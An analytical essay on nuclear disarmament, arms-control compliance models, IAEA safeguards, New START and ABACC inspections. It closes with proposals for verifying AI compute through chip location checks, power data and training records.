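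If war then seemed likely, each side would hurry to build weapons before its enemy did. Schelling expected that whichever side succeeded first would use its few bombs on the other's nuclear facilities, or threaten to attack unless the other let inspectors dismantle those facilities. It might also strike at the enemy's leaders and demand surrender, all in self-defence. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, and governments would keep rearmament plans as ready for immediate use as their old missiles had been.

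Schelling thought disarmament would amount to something close to a recessed arsenal anyway, but he expected rivals to maintain it in secret. Maintaining it openly has advantages. A government that hides a few bombs gains only a temporary lead, because its rivals can rebuild once they find out. If it expects them to rebuild, it has less reason to cheat, and they have less reason to insist on certainty before they disarm. Schelling suggested that mutual deterrence might continue in this form, with each state making it known that it would match any rearmament.

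But this works only if the capacity to rebuild can survive an attack by the first few bombs. During the Cold War the superpowers spent about two decades making their forces hard to destroy in a surprise attack, for instance by spreading missiles out so that no single bomb could hit more than one. Schelling warns that removing warheads from missiles would undo some of this work, because an attacker could disable the weapon by hitting the missile, the warhead in its store, or the transport between them. Inspections meant to reassure members that nobody is cheating would also reveal the locations of the stores to a cheater planning an attack.

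Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that such a race would not be automatic. He argued that Schelling overrates what a handful of bombs can achieve, since destroying cities has not won wars, and that governments would weigh the drawbacks of rearming before they began. He expected a disarmed world to have strong arrangements for responding promptly to violations with conventional forces, and he believed that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to matter. But he assumes, as Morgenthau did, that the powers would not have disarmed without first settling their main quarrels, and also that they would have lost faith in nuclear weapons. If Bollfrass is right, the settlement would be keeping the peace, and recessed arsenals would be tested only when it broke down.

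Better design could reduce the danger without removing it. Members could spread their rebuilding capacity across many buried sites, so that a few hidden bombs could not destroy all of it. This would be easier for large countries than for small ones, and very difficult for Israel. Schelling mentions a crash "rearmament agreement", in which all sides would build small deterrent forces under the existing inspections, and a union could write such a rule in advance. But as members make their rebuilding capacity better protected and quicker to use, they come closer to having ordinary arsenals again.

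Recessed arsenals would probably reduce the risk of war by accident or in haste, since nobody could launch within minutes. They could increase the risk in a long crisis between states that expect to fight, because each would fear that the other would finish assembling its weapons first. Schelling preferred smaller arsenals that were safe from surprise attack, and pointed out that no state had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 63 years. That record does not show that present arsenals would be safe in a great-power war. Lewis-Jones cites a recent wargame of a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange. A wargame cannot measure how likely such an exchange is, but this one shows that it can happen with experienced players and existing forces.

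### Would rivals accept Craig's world state?

Craig asks whether the United States would disarm under a regime dominated by Russian and Chinese officials. The same question applies to his own proposal, which would require more of every state than Deudney's. Each nuclear power would have to hand over all its weapons permanently to an authority that its rivals would help run. By his account, Stalin would never have agreed even to the weaker American proposals of the 1940s, and neither superpower would submit to a state it did not control.

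Craig answers that the great powers would have to compromise on a world state that was neither liberal nor led by the United States. This would remove one of Russia's and China's reasons for refusing, but it would give Americans a new one, since they would be placing themselves permanently under a government that might not protect their liberties. Craig relies on a shared fear of extinction to overcome such doubts. That fear has existed since at least the 1950s, and by his own account it led the superpowers to settle for mutual deterrence.

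A world state would not provide the certainty that Craig demands either. Schelling's plutonium would be as well hidden from a world police force as from international inspectors. A world state could search more freely and protect informers better, so the risk would be lower, but a region that had kept ten bombs could still defy it. The founding would be especially dangerous, because the existing powers would have to give up their weapons in some order before the new state had its monopoly, and the last to disarm would briefly be the strongest state on earth. During that period, the members would fear cheating as much as the members of Deudney's union would, and they would have more to lose if they misjudged each other.

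One way to overcome rivals' refusal is force. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, thought for a time that total disarmament would not occur and that global government was immediately necessary. Craig's earlier essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that Russell argued only a war against the Soviet Union could bring about global government. Such a war would now mean attacking a country with a large nuclear arsenal to prevent nuclear war.

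In a 2019 article that Lewis-Jones quotes, Deudney wrote that states are "far more likely" to agree on verifiable mutual reductions than to create a central body with decisive military power. This is persuasive, because each step towards his union would require less of governments than a world state would, and a government that lost confidence could stop or turn back. Because governments could do this, the union would protect people less securely than a working world state. But a world state cannot protect anyone until rival states agree to found it, and Craig gives little reason to think they will.

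Lewis-Jones argues that governments also refuse because nuclear deterrence has become part of their sense of who they are, even though it endangers their survival. As an example, he cites NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. A government that merely feared cheating could make the same declaration, so the example does not show which explanation is right. If he is right, though, neither better inspection nor a well-designed union would be enough to persuade states to disarm.

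Some writers have hoped that a limited use of nuclear weapons would shock governments into founding a new order. Craig thinks agreement has to come first, because the survivors of a general nuclear war might see the case for world government when it was too late to benefit from it. Deudney once hoped that nuclear use would prompt reform, but by 2016 he had lost much of his confidence in this and thought a first use might instead begin a long period of arms racing and further nuclear attacks.

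## Why states keep limits that nobody can impose on them

Deudney's union would have no common enforcer, so it could last only if each member had its own reasons to keep the limits. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning each party keeps it because it would be worse off breaking it. Many scholars have doubted that sovereign states can sustain one for long unless a dominant state supports it.

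### Whether order needs a hegemon

Hegemonic stability theory is based on this doubt. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes it as the view that strong international regimes develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. A regime here is a set of rules and shared expectations in one area of policy, such as trade or arms.

The economist Charles Kindleberger came to the theory by studying the Great Depression. He wrote in 1973 that the world economy needs "one stabilizer" (quoted in Stone, Slantchev and London, *Choosing How to Cooperate*, 2008). He reasoned that stability is a public good, which countries enjoy whether or not they help provide it, so each has a reason to leave the task to others. A dominant state gains so much from stability that it will provide it alone. Supporters of the theory usually point to Britain in the decades before 1900 and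 the United States after 1945, when international trade was unusually open.

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, put more weight on coercion. He argues that dominant states make the rules to suit themselves, and that weaker states mostly obey because of the dominant states' prestige, by which he means their reputation for power. He calls the great peace treaties from 1648 to 1919 the constitution of the state system, but traces their authority to the winners' ability to enforce them. Ikenberry studied the same treaties for signs that the winners had restrained themselves.

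Gilpin also explains how such an order breaks down. Prestige changes more slowly than power, so a rising state can grow strong before others treat it as strong. Once they notice, the old leader can no longer impose its will and the rising state demands new rules. In the past, a great war usually decided who wrote them. If Gilpin is right, limits that suit one distribution of power are unlikely to last once that distribution changes.

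Keohane (1984) argued in *After Hegemony* that regimes can outlast the hegemons that help create them, because states find it easier to maintain a regime than to create one. He thought a few strong states could take over the hegemon's work if they monitored one another and made each other's benefits depend on continued compliance. The economic summits of his day brought together only seven leaders, and in a group that small each government can see what the others do and respond.

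Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory works only if states are incapable of collective action, which is the point in dispute. Without that assumption, a small group of large states can supply what a hegemon would. His models show that a hegemon's decline can leave states collectively better off and divide the benefits more fairly. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal's conclusion but called his defence of it ill-founded and offered a different model. Joanne Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought the critics had overstated their case.

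Stone and colleagues later combined the public-goods problem with repeated dealings between states. In their model, a leading state chooses its partners and decides how much effort each must make. They simulated 2,000 sets of states for each of 25 distributions of size. Larger leaders demanded more and kept smaller coalitions. One reason is that a very large leader cannot credibly threaten to stop contributing when others shirk, since it would lose too much. The results suggest that a weaker leader can be an advantage. But every version of the model has a leader that sets the terms, so we cannot infer from it whether a group of equals could manage without one.

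The historical evidence for hegemonic stability theory is weak. Stone and colleagues report mixed results from tests on trade, and note that the United States preferred bilateral deals in the 1930s, when it was already the dominant industrial power. The evidence for the theory's critics is also limited. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers took over the American role in the world economy from the mid-1970s. But most of these powers were American allies, and the United States was still by far the strongest member of the group.

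Economic cooperation also differs from arms control in how members can punish a cheat. Keohane notes that only members of the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing countries, have a right to its emergency oil, so the group can shut out a country that does not contribute. In arms control, a state that secretly builds forbidden weapons benefits from its rivals' restraint for as long as it lasts. The rivals can take that benefit away only by arming as well, which also hurts them.

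### When compliance pays

Keohane based much of his argument on the prisoner's dilemma, a game about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess and serve a year in prison, although each would have served only thirty days if both had stayed silent.

Two states under an arms limit can face a prisoner's dilemma. In each period, a state gets R if both comply, T if it cheats undetected, S if it complies while its rival cheats, and P once the limits have collapsed. T is the largest of the four, followed by R, P and S, so two states that meet only once will both cheat.

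States that deal with each other year after year also have to consider what happens after a violation is discovered. The outcome depends on the detection lag k, the number of periods before the other states discover it. It also depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a government values the next period's payoff compared with this one's.

Suppose that the limits collapse for good once the others discover a violation. A state that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T for k periods and P in every period after that, which is worth [(1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P]/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

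R ≥ (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P,

which can be rearranged as

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side compares what a state gains by cheating with what it loses when the limits collapse. The left-hand side is the weight the government gives today to the periods after the cheating is discovered, and it shrinks as the lag before discovery grows.

For example, let R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. If T = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, a state does better by complying if the lag is at most six periods. If T = 10, the right-hand side rises to about 0.78 and the lag can be at most two periods. If each period is a year, inspectors have six years to find the violation in the first case and two in the second.

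A less patient government, perhaps one whose leaders doubt that they will stay in power, is harder to restrain. With δ = 0.7, the tolerable lag for T = 5 falls to one period. For T = 10, the government would cheat even if it expected discovery after one period.

Permanent collapse is a harsh assumption, and Stone and colleagues let cooperation resume after a fixed number of periods of punishment. If T = 5 and δ = 0.9, two periods of punishment are enough to deter a violation that the others detect after one period. Detection after three periods requires five periods of punishment, and detection after six requires twenty-one. Slow detection therefore requires very long punishment, which may be difficult to sustain.

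The others must also be willing to carry out the punishment. In Stone and colleagues' model, a leader may prefer to carry on without a small member that cheats, and a member that foresees this will cheat. Nuclear powers could face the same problem if a small member rebuilt a few weapons, because the large powers might decide that rearming against each other would be worse for them than tolerating the violation.

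Stone and colleagues treat an international institution as an investment that shortens the time a cheat goes unpunished. Inspectors would do this in an arms agreement. In their model, institutions bring in more members and let the leader ask more of each, but only leaders above a certain size find them worth the cost. Rivals without a leader would have to share that cost or adapt existing institutions.

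### When a cheat might win

In the game so far, a cheat enjoys a temporary gain and then suffers with everyone else. That is a reasonable picture of a hidden tariff, but a state that breaks an arms limit may hope for a breakout, in which it acquires the forbidden capability before the others can respond. Let q be the probability that it succeeds, and W the value per period of the lasting dominance that follows. If it fails, the limits collapse as before. Compliance now pays only if

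R ≥ (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k[qW + (1 − q)P].

With R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9, T = W = 5 and a lag of one period, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 1.4 + 3.6q, so compliance stops paying once q, the probability of success, exceeds about 0.44. The table gives this threshold for longer lags and a larger prize.

| Detection lag | Highest q if W = 5 | Highest q if W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 3 periods | 0.31 | 0.14 |
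| 6 periods | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With a lag of six periods, the agreement just holds if cheats cannot win, but even a small chance of victory upsets it. The lag also does more harm than the table shows, because a state with more time to build in secret is more likely to succeed, so q tends to rise with k.

Patience also helps less when dominance is permanent. In the basic game, a patient enough government complies however long the lag is. Here, a patient government also places a high value on the prize. As δ approaches 1, the condition for compliance becomes q ≤ (R − P)/(W − P), where the right-hand side is 0.5 for W = 5. If q is above that bound, no amount of patience makes compliance worthwhile.

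Nobody can measure these payoffs for a real government, so the thresholds are only illustrations. But the model shows that Deudney's recessed arsenals would have to let rivals rebuild quickly enough to reduce both a cheat's chance of success and how long it dominates. In Schelling's race to rearm, the first few bombs destroy the other side's capacity to rebuild, so q and W are both high and the limit fails.

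Governments may overestimate what they would gain by breaking out of the limits. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. But a government acts on what it believes, including what it believes about its rivals. If Russia thought the United States had a 60 percent chance of a successful breakout, it would expect the Americans to cheat and would have little reason to comply itself. A fast-advancing technology such as AI could make such fears more common because a short lead might seem decisive.

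### A constitution as a signal to resist

Both conditions also assume that each state expects the others to comply. If everyone expects cheating, cheating is the best response, even where mutual compliance would be stable. Stone and colleagues note that a repeated game like theirs has infinitely many equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which no player gains by changing course alone. The players still have to settle on one.

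*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) asks this question inside a state, where rulers control the government and yet sometimes respect limits on their power. In Weingast's model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. The ruler can abuse one group as long as the other accepts it, but loses power if both resist. Each group hesitates to resist because it will fail and suffer for it if it acts alone, and because the two may disagree about what counts as abuse.

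A constitution helps the two groups coordinate by stating in advance which acts both will treat as a violation. When the ruler commits one, each group knows that it should resist and expects the other to do the same. The ruler foresees this joint resistance and so keeps within limits that the written rule could not enforce by itself.

The same reasoning can apply to several powers facing the strongest among them. Suppose the strongest breaks a limit and a weaker power, B, loses 3 units as a result. Resisting uses up 1 unit for each state that does it, and it succeeds only if B and another power, C, both resist. If B resists alone, it loses 4. C is not under threat, so it could save 1 unit by staying out. But if the strongest power then threatened B and C equally often, C would lose an average of 1.5 a year. With δ = 0.9, that future loss is worth 13.5 today, so C should help.

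Weingast says that differences between citizens make it hard for them to coordinate without some central device. The strongest power will try to keep C from joining B by offering C a share of the gains or promising to leave it alone. The Soviet Union accepted such an offer in 1939 and divided Poland with Germany, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. C should join B only if it doubts that the strongest power would keep its promise.

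This gives a practical reason for the features that make a limit constitutional. A general rule protects C as well as B, so C has a stake in defending it. A precise rule leaves C less room to deny that a violation has occurred. If a treaty banned "excessive" missile forces, C could always argue that a state's forces were not excessive, but it would be harder to deny a violation of a 500-missile limit.

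Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and placed new limits on the crown. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, had already studied how that settlement changed the government's behaviour. They observe, in a passage reproduced in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, that a rule's effects depend on whether the sovereign can easily revise it.

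Greif and Rubin dispute parts of this account in *Endogenous Political Legitimacy*. They point out that Parliament had no army in 1688 and could not credibly threaten to create one. The army that invaded England was William's and came from the Netherlands. This weakens the analogy, because an agreement among all the major powers could not count on help from outside.

Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, used data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament to track how elite coalitions formed and broke apart. He concludes that the settlement's main achievement was a solid coalition of elites who largely agreed on the issues behind the earlier crises. This fits Weingast's idea that limits depend on people ready to defend them together. It also suggests that these people may have to settle their main quarrels first, as Morgenthau thought the nuclear powers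 would have to.

Rival powers are also at a disadvantage compared with citizens because a ruler who loses all support falls from power, while a state that angers every other state keeps its government, territory and weapons. Resistance among states therefore requires more sacrifice and is less decisive, and nuclear weapons make it riskier against a great power.

### The realist objections

Kenneth Waltz argued that states in anarchy must provide for their own security. A state offered a mutual gain therefore has to ask which side will gain more, since the other could use a larger share to threaten it later. John Mearsheimer developed this objection in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), arguing that fear of cheating and concern about relative gains both hold back cooperation. He also argued that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have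 little effect of their own on whether states go to war.

The repeated-game argument answers the objection about cheating if detection is fast and a breakout is unlikely to succeed. Keohane adopted the realists' assumption that states are rational and selfish, so his case does not depend on goodwill. The repeated-game argument is much less convincing for weapons that a state can hide for years or use to disarm its rivals.

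Relative gains are harder to deal with. Suppose a government subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, and a state gets S = 0 while its rival cheats. With T = 5 and the other numbers unchanged, the longest tolerable lag falls from six periods to two. If the government subtracts all of its rival's payoff, no lag is short enough, because the government then places no value on a gain that both sides share equally.

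Few governments can care only about how they fare relative to a rival when it comes to nuclear weapons, since they would not welcome a war that destroyed both sides equally. The superpowers did sign arms-control treaties during the Cold War. But even a moderate concern about relative gains would make an agreement more fragile, and governments are likely to be more concerned about them when the rival is a possible enemy than when it is a trading partner.

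Weingast's model suggests an answer to Mearsheimer's view of institutions, since it shows how a rule with no army of its own could restrain a strong state. The other powers supply the force, and the rule helps them use it together. Schweller's choice between institutions that serve the strong and institutions too weak to bind them leaves out this possibility. The objection still holds when one state is stronger than all the others combined, because that state would be a hegemon and a rule that signals when to resist would be of little use to the others.

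### Shifting power

The models described so far keep the states' strength constant. In reality it changes, and a state that accepts a limit today may be able to overturn it in ten years. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained how this can lead to war even when both sides know each other's strength and would prefer a peaceful bargain. A rising state cannot commit itself not to use its future advantage, so the declining state may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), emphasising large and rapid shifts in power.

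In a simple example of the difficulty, two states divide benefits worth 10 units a year, and the winner of a war would take them all. One state is declining. It has a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only a 40 percent chance from next year onwards. Each side would lose the equivalent of 1 unit a year by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 6 units a year to the declining state (70 percent of 10, minus 1).

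After the shift, the rising state needs to offer only 3 units a year to prevent a war. Even if it gave up all 10 units this year, the declining state would average only 3.7 units a year with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, so the declining state would rather fight. Both sides would do better with a permanent division of 7 and 3, but the declining state has no reason to believe that its rival would honour it.

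If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 67 percent and stayed there, the same concession would give it an average of 6.13 units a year, enough to keep the peace. So a gradual change can still allow a bargain that a sudden change would prevent.

A limit on weapons can help if the weapons would cause the shift in power. Two states that agree not to build a new type of missile keep either one from gaining an advantage by building it first. This is an important reason to act early, before either side knows who would win the race. But the limit depends on verification, because a state that suspects the other of secret work will still fear the shift.

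A limit is less useful against changes it does not cover. In a review of Ikenberry's edited collection on Gilpin's work, Monteiro summarises Gilpin's view that the spread of technology and production makes economies grow at different rates, so great powers keep rising and falling. An agreement that fixed the number of warheads would not stop one member from growing richer, improving its conventional forces or developing AI that could locate the others' submarines, and the others' position might become much worse even if they kept every rule.

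An expected shift in power can damage an agreement before the shift happens. If everyone knew that one power would break out in exactly ten years, no one would gain by complying in the tenth year. That would leave no future cooperation to protect in the ninth year, and so on back to the present. Keohane doubts that real players would follow such a "perverse and self-defeating" calculation, and governments rarely know when a rival will overtake them. The danger is greater when they think they know the date and believe it is near, because they then have little future cooperation to lose by breaking the limit first.

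## Verification between rivals

The detection lag depends on what governments let their rivals see. Even a government that follows every rule has reasons to hide things. An inspector who visits an air base to look for forbidden missiles will also learn where its radars are and how many of its aircraft can fly.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms. A state could remove that fear by admitting enough inspectors, so an explanation must also account for why it refuses to admit them.

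In their model, one state could arm in secret, and its rival could respond by attacking or by arming too. Both would gain if the first state stayed unarmed in return for better terms in their disputes. The first state also decides whether to admit inspectors, who would make the rival more likely to detect secret work before it succeeds.

An agreement has to meet two requirements, one of which is transparency. Detection must be likely enough that a state would expect to lose by arming in secret. The required chance of detection is higher if the state could arm faster or would gain more by arming. Suppose that conflict would destroy 20 units of value, new weapons would be worth 50 units to their owner, each period of secret work uses up 1 unit, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the work has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the rival needs about a 10 percent chance of detecting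 it, and this rises to about 56 percent if the chance of success is 30 percent.

The security requirement sets an upper limit on inspection. Inspectors must not learn so much that their government would gain more by attacking, or by building arms to exploit what they found, than by keeping the agreement. If transparency requires more inspection than security allows, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections gave away nothing of military value, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see any violation at once and respond as it would have without an agreement. This is more hopeful than the earlier model of breakout, which fixed what each state gained by complying, because here the rival can offer concessions in return for restraint.

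Their evidence comes from three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States could not count on finding Iraqi weapons programmes without inspectors, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But Saddam lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites tied to his security, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

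Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, since Washington was already trying to overthrow Saddam, and Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. There is much stronger evidence, including recordings of Saddam's meetings, that fear of spying shaped Iraq's behaviour.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in plain view, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have told the difference. France insisted on inspection. Britain refused it, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers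 feared that if inspectors exposed the shortage, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

During the Cold War, satellites made the first agreement on strategic arms (SALT I) possible, because each side could count the other's missile silos from space. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could easily miss. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories. The two sides settled for narrower access. At one missile plant, for example, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

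The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also had far better access to British and American deliberations than to Soviet ones.

How severe the trade-off is depends on what the parties agree to limit. Plants that produce fissile material are large, few and slow, while a small team could quickly assemble a weapon on a military base and pass off its tests as work on conventional explosives.

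### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to making them. Each state first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every facility that will handle it, starting when it decides to build. Inspectors compare the finished building with the design, because an undeclared pipe or door could be used to remove material.

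The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. It divides the plant into areas, measures everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically takes a physical inventory. If an area began the year with 200 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg and shipped 40 kg, it should hold 210 kg. If the operator finds only 207 kg, the missing 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". Inspectors check the records and take their own measurements, then ask whether measurement error could explain the difference.

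The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. The timeliness goals in the table, which set how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion, come from the agency's 2001 glossary. They apply until the agency concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

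| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

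For the most dangerous material, the target time for detection is longer than the time needed to make bomb parts. A state that seized plutonium metal just after an inspection could have the parts ready weeks before the next one. Safeguards on such material therefore deter mainly because discovery is likely soon afterwards, and other states may have very little time to respond.

Accounting also becomes less reliable as plants grow. The 2001 glossary sets the acceptable rate of false alarms at 5 percent or less, and a "high" probability of detection at 90 percent. Inspectors can detect a loss of 8 kg by those standards only if the standard error of the whole balance is below about 2.7 kg. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1 percent would have a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

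Seals and cameras cover some of this gap. An inspector who has measured a container can seal it, and on the next visit only needs to check that the seal is intact. A broken seal counts as an anomaly even if nothing is missing, so a state cannot end the matter by blaming carelessness. Cameras record movements in places such as storage ponds while no inspector is present.

Inspectors use environmental sampling to look for activities that a state has not declared. They wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories analyse the dust for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level, and the traces are very hard to remove completely. In 1992 such analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

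All these methods work best at places that inspectors can already enter. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA began reforms in 1993 that led to the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on many more activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, and gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. The agency can then check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

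Safeguards can also ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. If a step in a plant involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special accounting area around that step. Inspectors then measure what goes in and comes out without seeing the process.

These methods have been used much less among the strongest military powers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's conclusions for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those conclusions cover only selected facilities and allow for material withdrawn from safeguards. None of the five governments lets the IAEA count its warheads.

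### New START and ABACC

The United States and Russia let each other count some of their nuclear weapons under New START. The treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each government gave the other a database of its missiles, bombers and launchers. It also sent a notice whenever it moved one to another base or took one out of service. The two governments exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices.

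Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. Together they made 328, almost all that the treaty allowed, before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. A team flew into the country and named the base it wanted to inspect only after landing. The hosts then stopped moving missiles there and said how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors chose a missile, the hosts opened its nose behind covers, and the inspectors counted the objects underneath. If the hosts said that an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

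A Russian officer could confirm that an American missile carried one warhead without seeing the warhead's shape. The inspections covered only a sample, but the hosts did not know which base or missile the team would choose, so inspectors might discover any false entry in the database.

New START left out warheads in storage, and each country had many of them. This is a serious gap for Deudney's recessed arsenals, which would consist largely of stored warheads, parts and material. Proving that a sealed container holds a real warhead is also much harder than counting warheads on a missile, because the measurements needed can reveal the warhead's design.

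The arrangement depended on political relations as well as technique. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START and several earlier treaties with making the security environment more predictable. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine and three years before the treaty expired.

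Argentina and Brazil have kept inspecting each other's nuclear facilities since the early 1990s. Both had built uranium enrichment plants in secret, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) lists ABACC's mutual inspections as an addition to IAEA safeguards.

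ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows roughly a hundred inspectors from the two countries' nuclear institutions. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, with about a hundred visits a year in total. Many inspectors know how an operator could hide something because they work in the same field. Each country is both inspector and host, so it has a reason to make the checks strict enough to be useful but limited enough to accept.

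The trade-off between verification and secrecy also arose in Brazil's dispute with the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. Brazil and the agency agreed that screens would hide the machines while inspectors examined the pipes and valves around them.

ABACC is good evidence that two neighbours can check each other without a dominant state in charge, but weaker evidence that nuclear-armed rivals can. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a bomb to give up, and they had settled their main dispute, over dams on the Paraná River, in 1979. The United States had restricted nuclear exports to both, and the IAEA joined their arrangement within months, so outsiders provided some pressure and a second set of checks.

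Domestic change probably helped too. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty from events such as a change of leaders can make arms control possible. Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new civilian presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants.

### What rivals could check in AI

Like the battleships of the 1930s, the largest AI data centres are hard to hide. They are enormous buildings that draw as much power as a city, so a rival can find them from space. But their chips, like the aircraft factories of that decade, also serve civilian purposes that states do not want to give up. Vaynman and Volpe describe this dilemma for arms control in *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

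Most proposals would measure compute, since training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling these chips. The table gives his ratings for the mechanisms most useful to inspectors. "Needs research" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

| What inspectors would check | Means | Maturity |
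|---|---|---|
| The hardware in a declared data centre | On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Whether a large facility is running | Electricity data and infrared images | Deployable now, for rough detection |
| Where chips are | Timed signals to trusted servers | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| How much computation a chip has done | Secure counters on the chip | Needs research |
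| How a developer trained a model | Saved records and partial reruns | Needs research |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, and several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Such checks are needed because shipping papers can be falsified. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips this way. But inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location what it is computing.

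Power use gives a rough indication of AI training, because training keeps many chips busy for weeks. Climate simulations can look similar, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power data would raise a false alarm. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but in data centres where nobody was trying to hide it. Developers could also split the work to avoid detection. By one calculation Ansari cites, they could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as 58 smaller jobs.

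To make the training run itself verifiable, a developer would save copies of the unfinished model at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector could pick one interval, repeat that part of the training, and check whether it produced the next saved copy. As with the choice of a single missile under New START, the developer would not know in advance which interval the inspector would test. But the inspector would need the model and its data, which are the secrets a developer most wants to protect. One proposal is to run the test on neutral computers that both sides trust.

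Secure counters on chips would reveal less, because they could report the amount of computation without revealing its content. Ansari cites an estimate that these mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, so the whole process might take five and a half to eight years. Governments might also disagree about who may set the rules inside the chip. Hardware rules signed by several states are meant to solve this problem.

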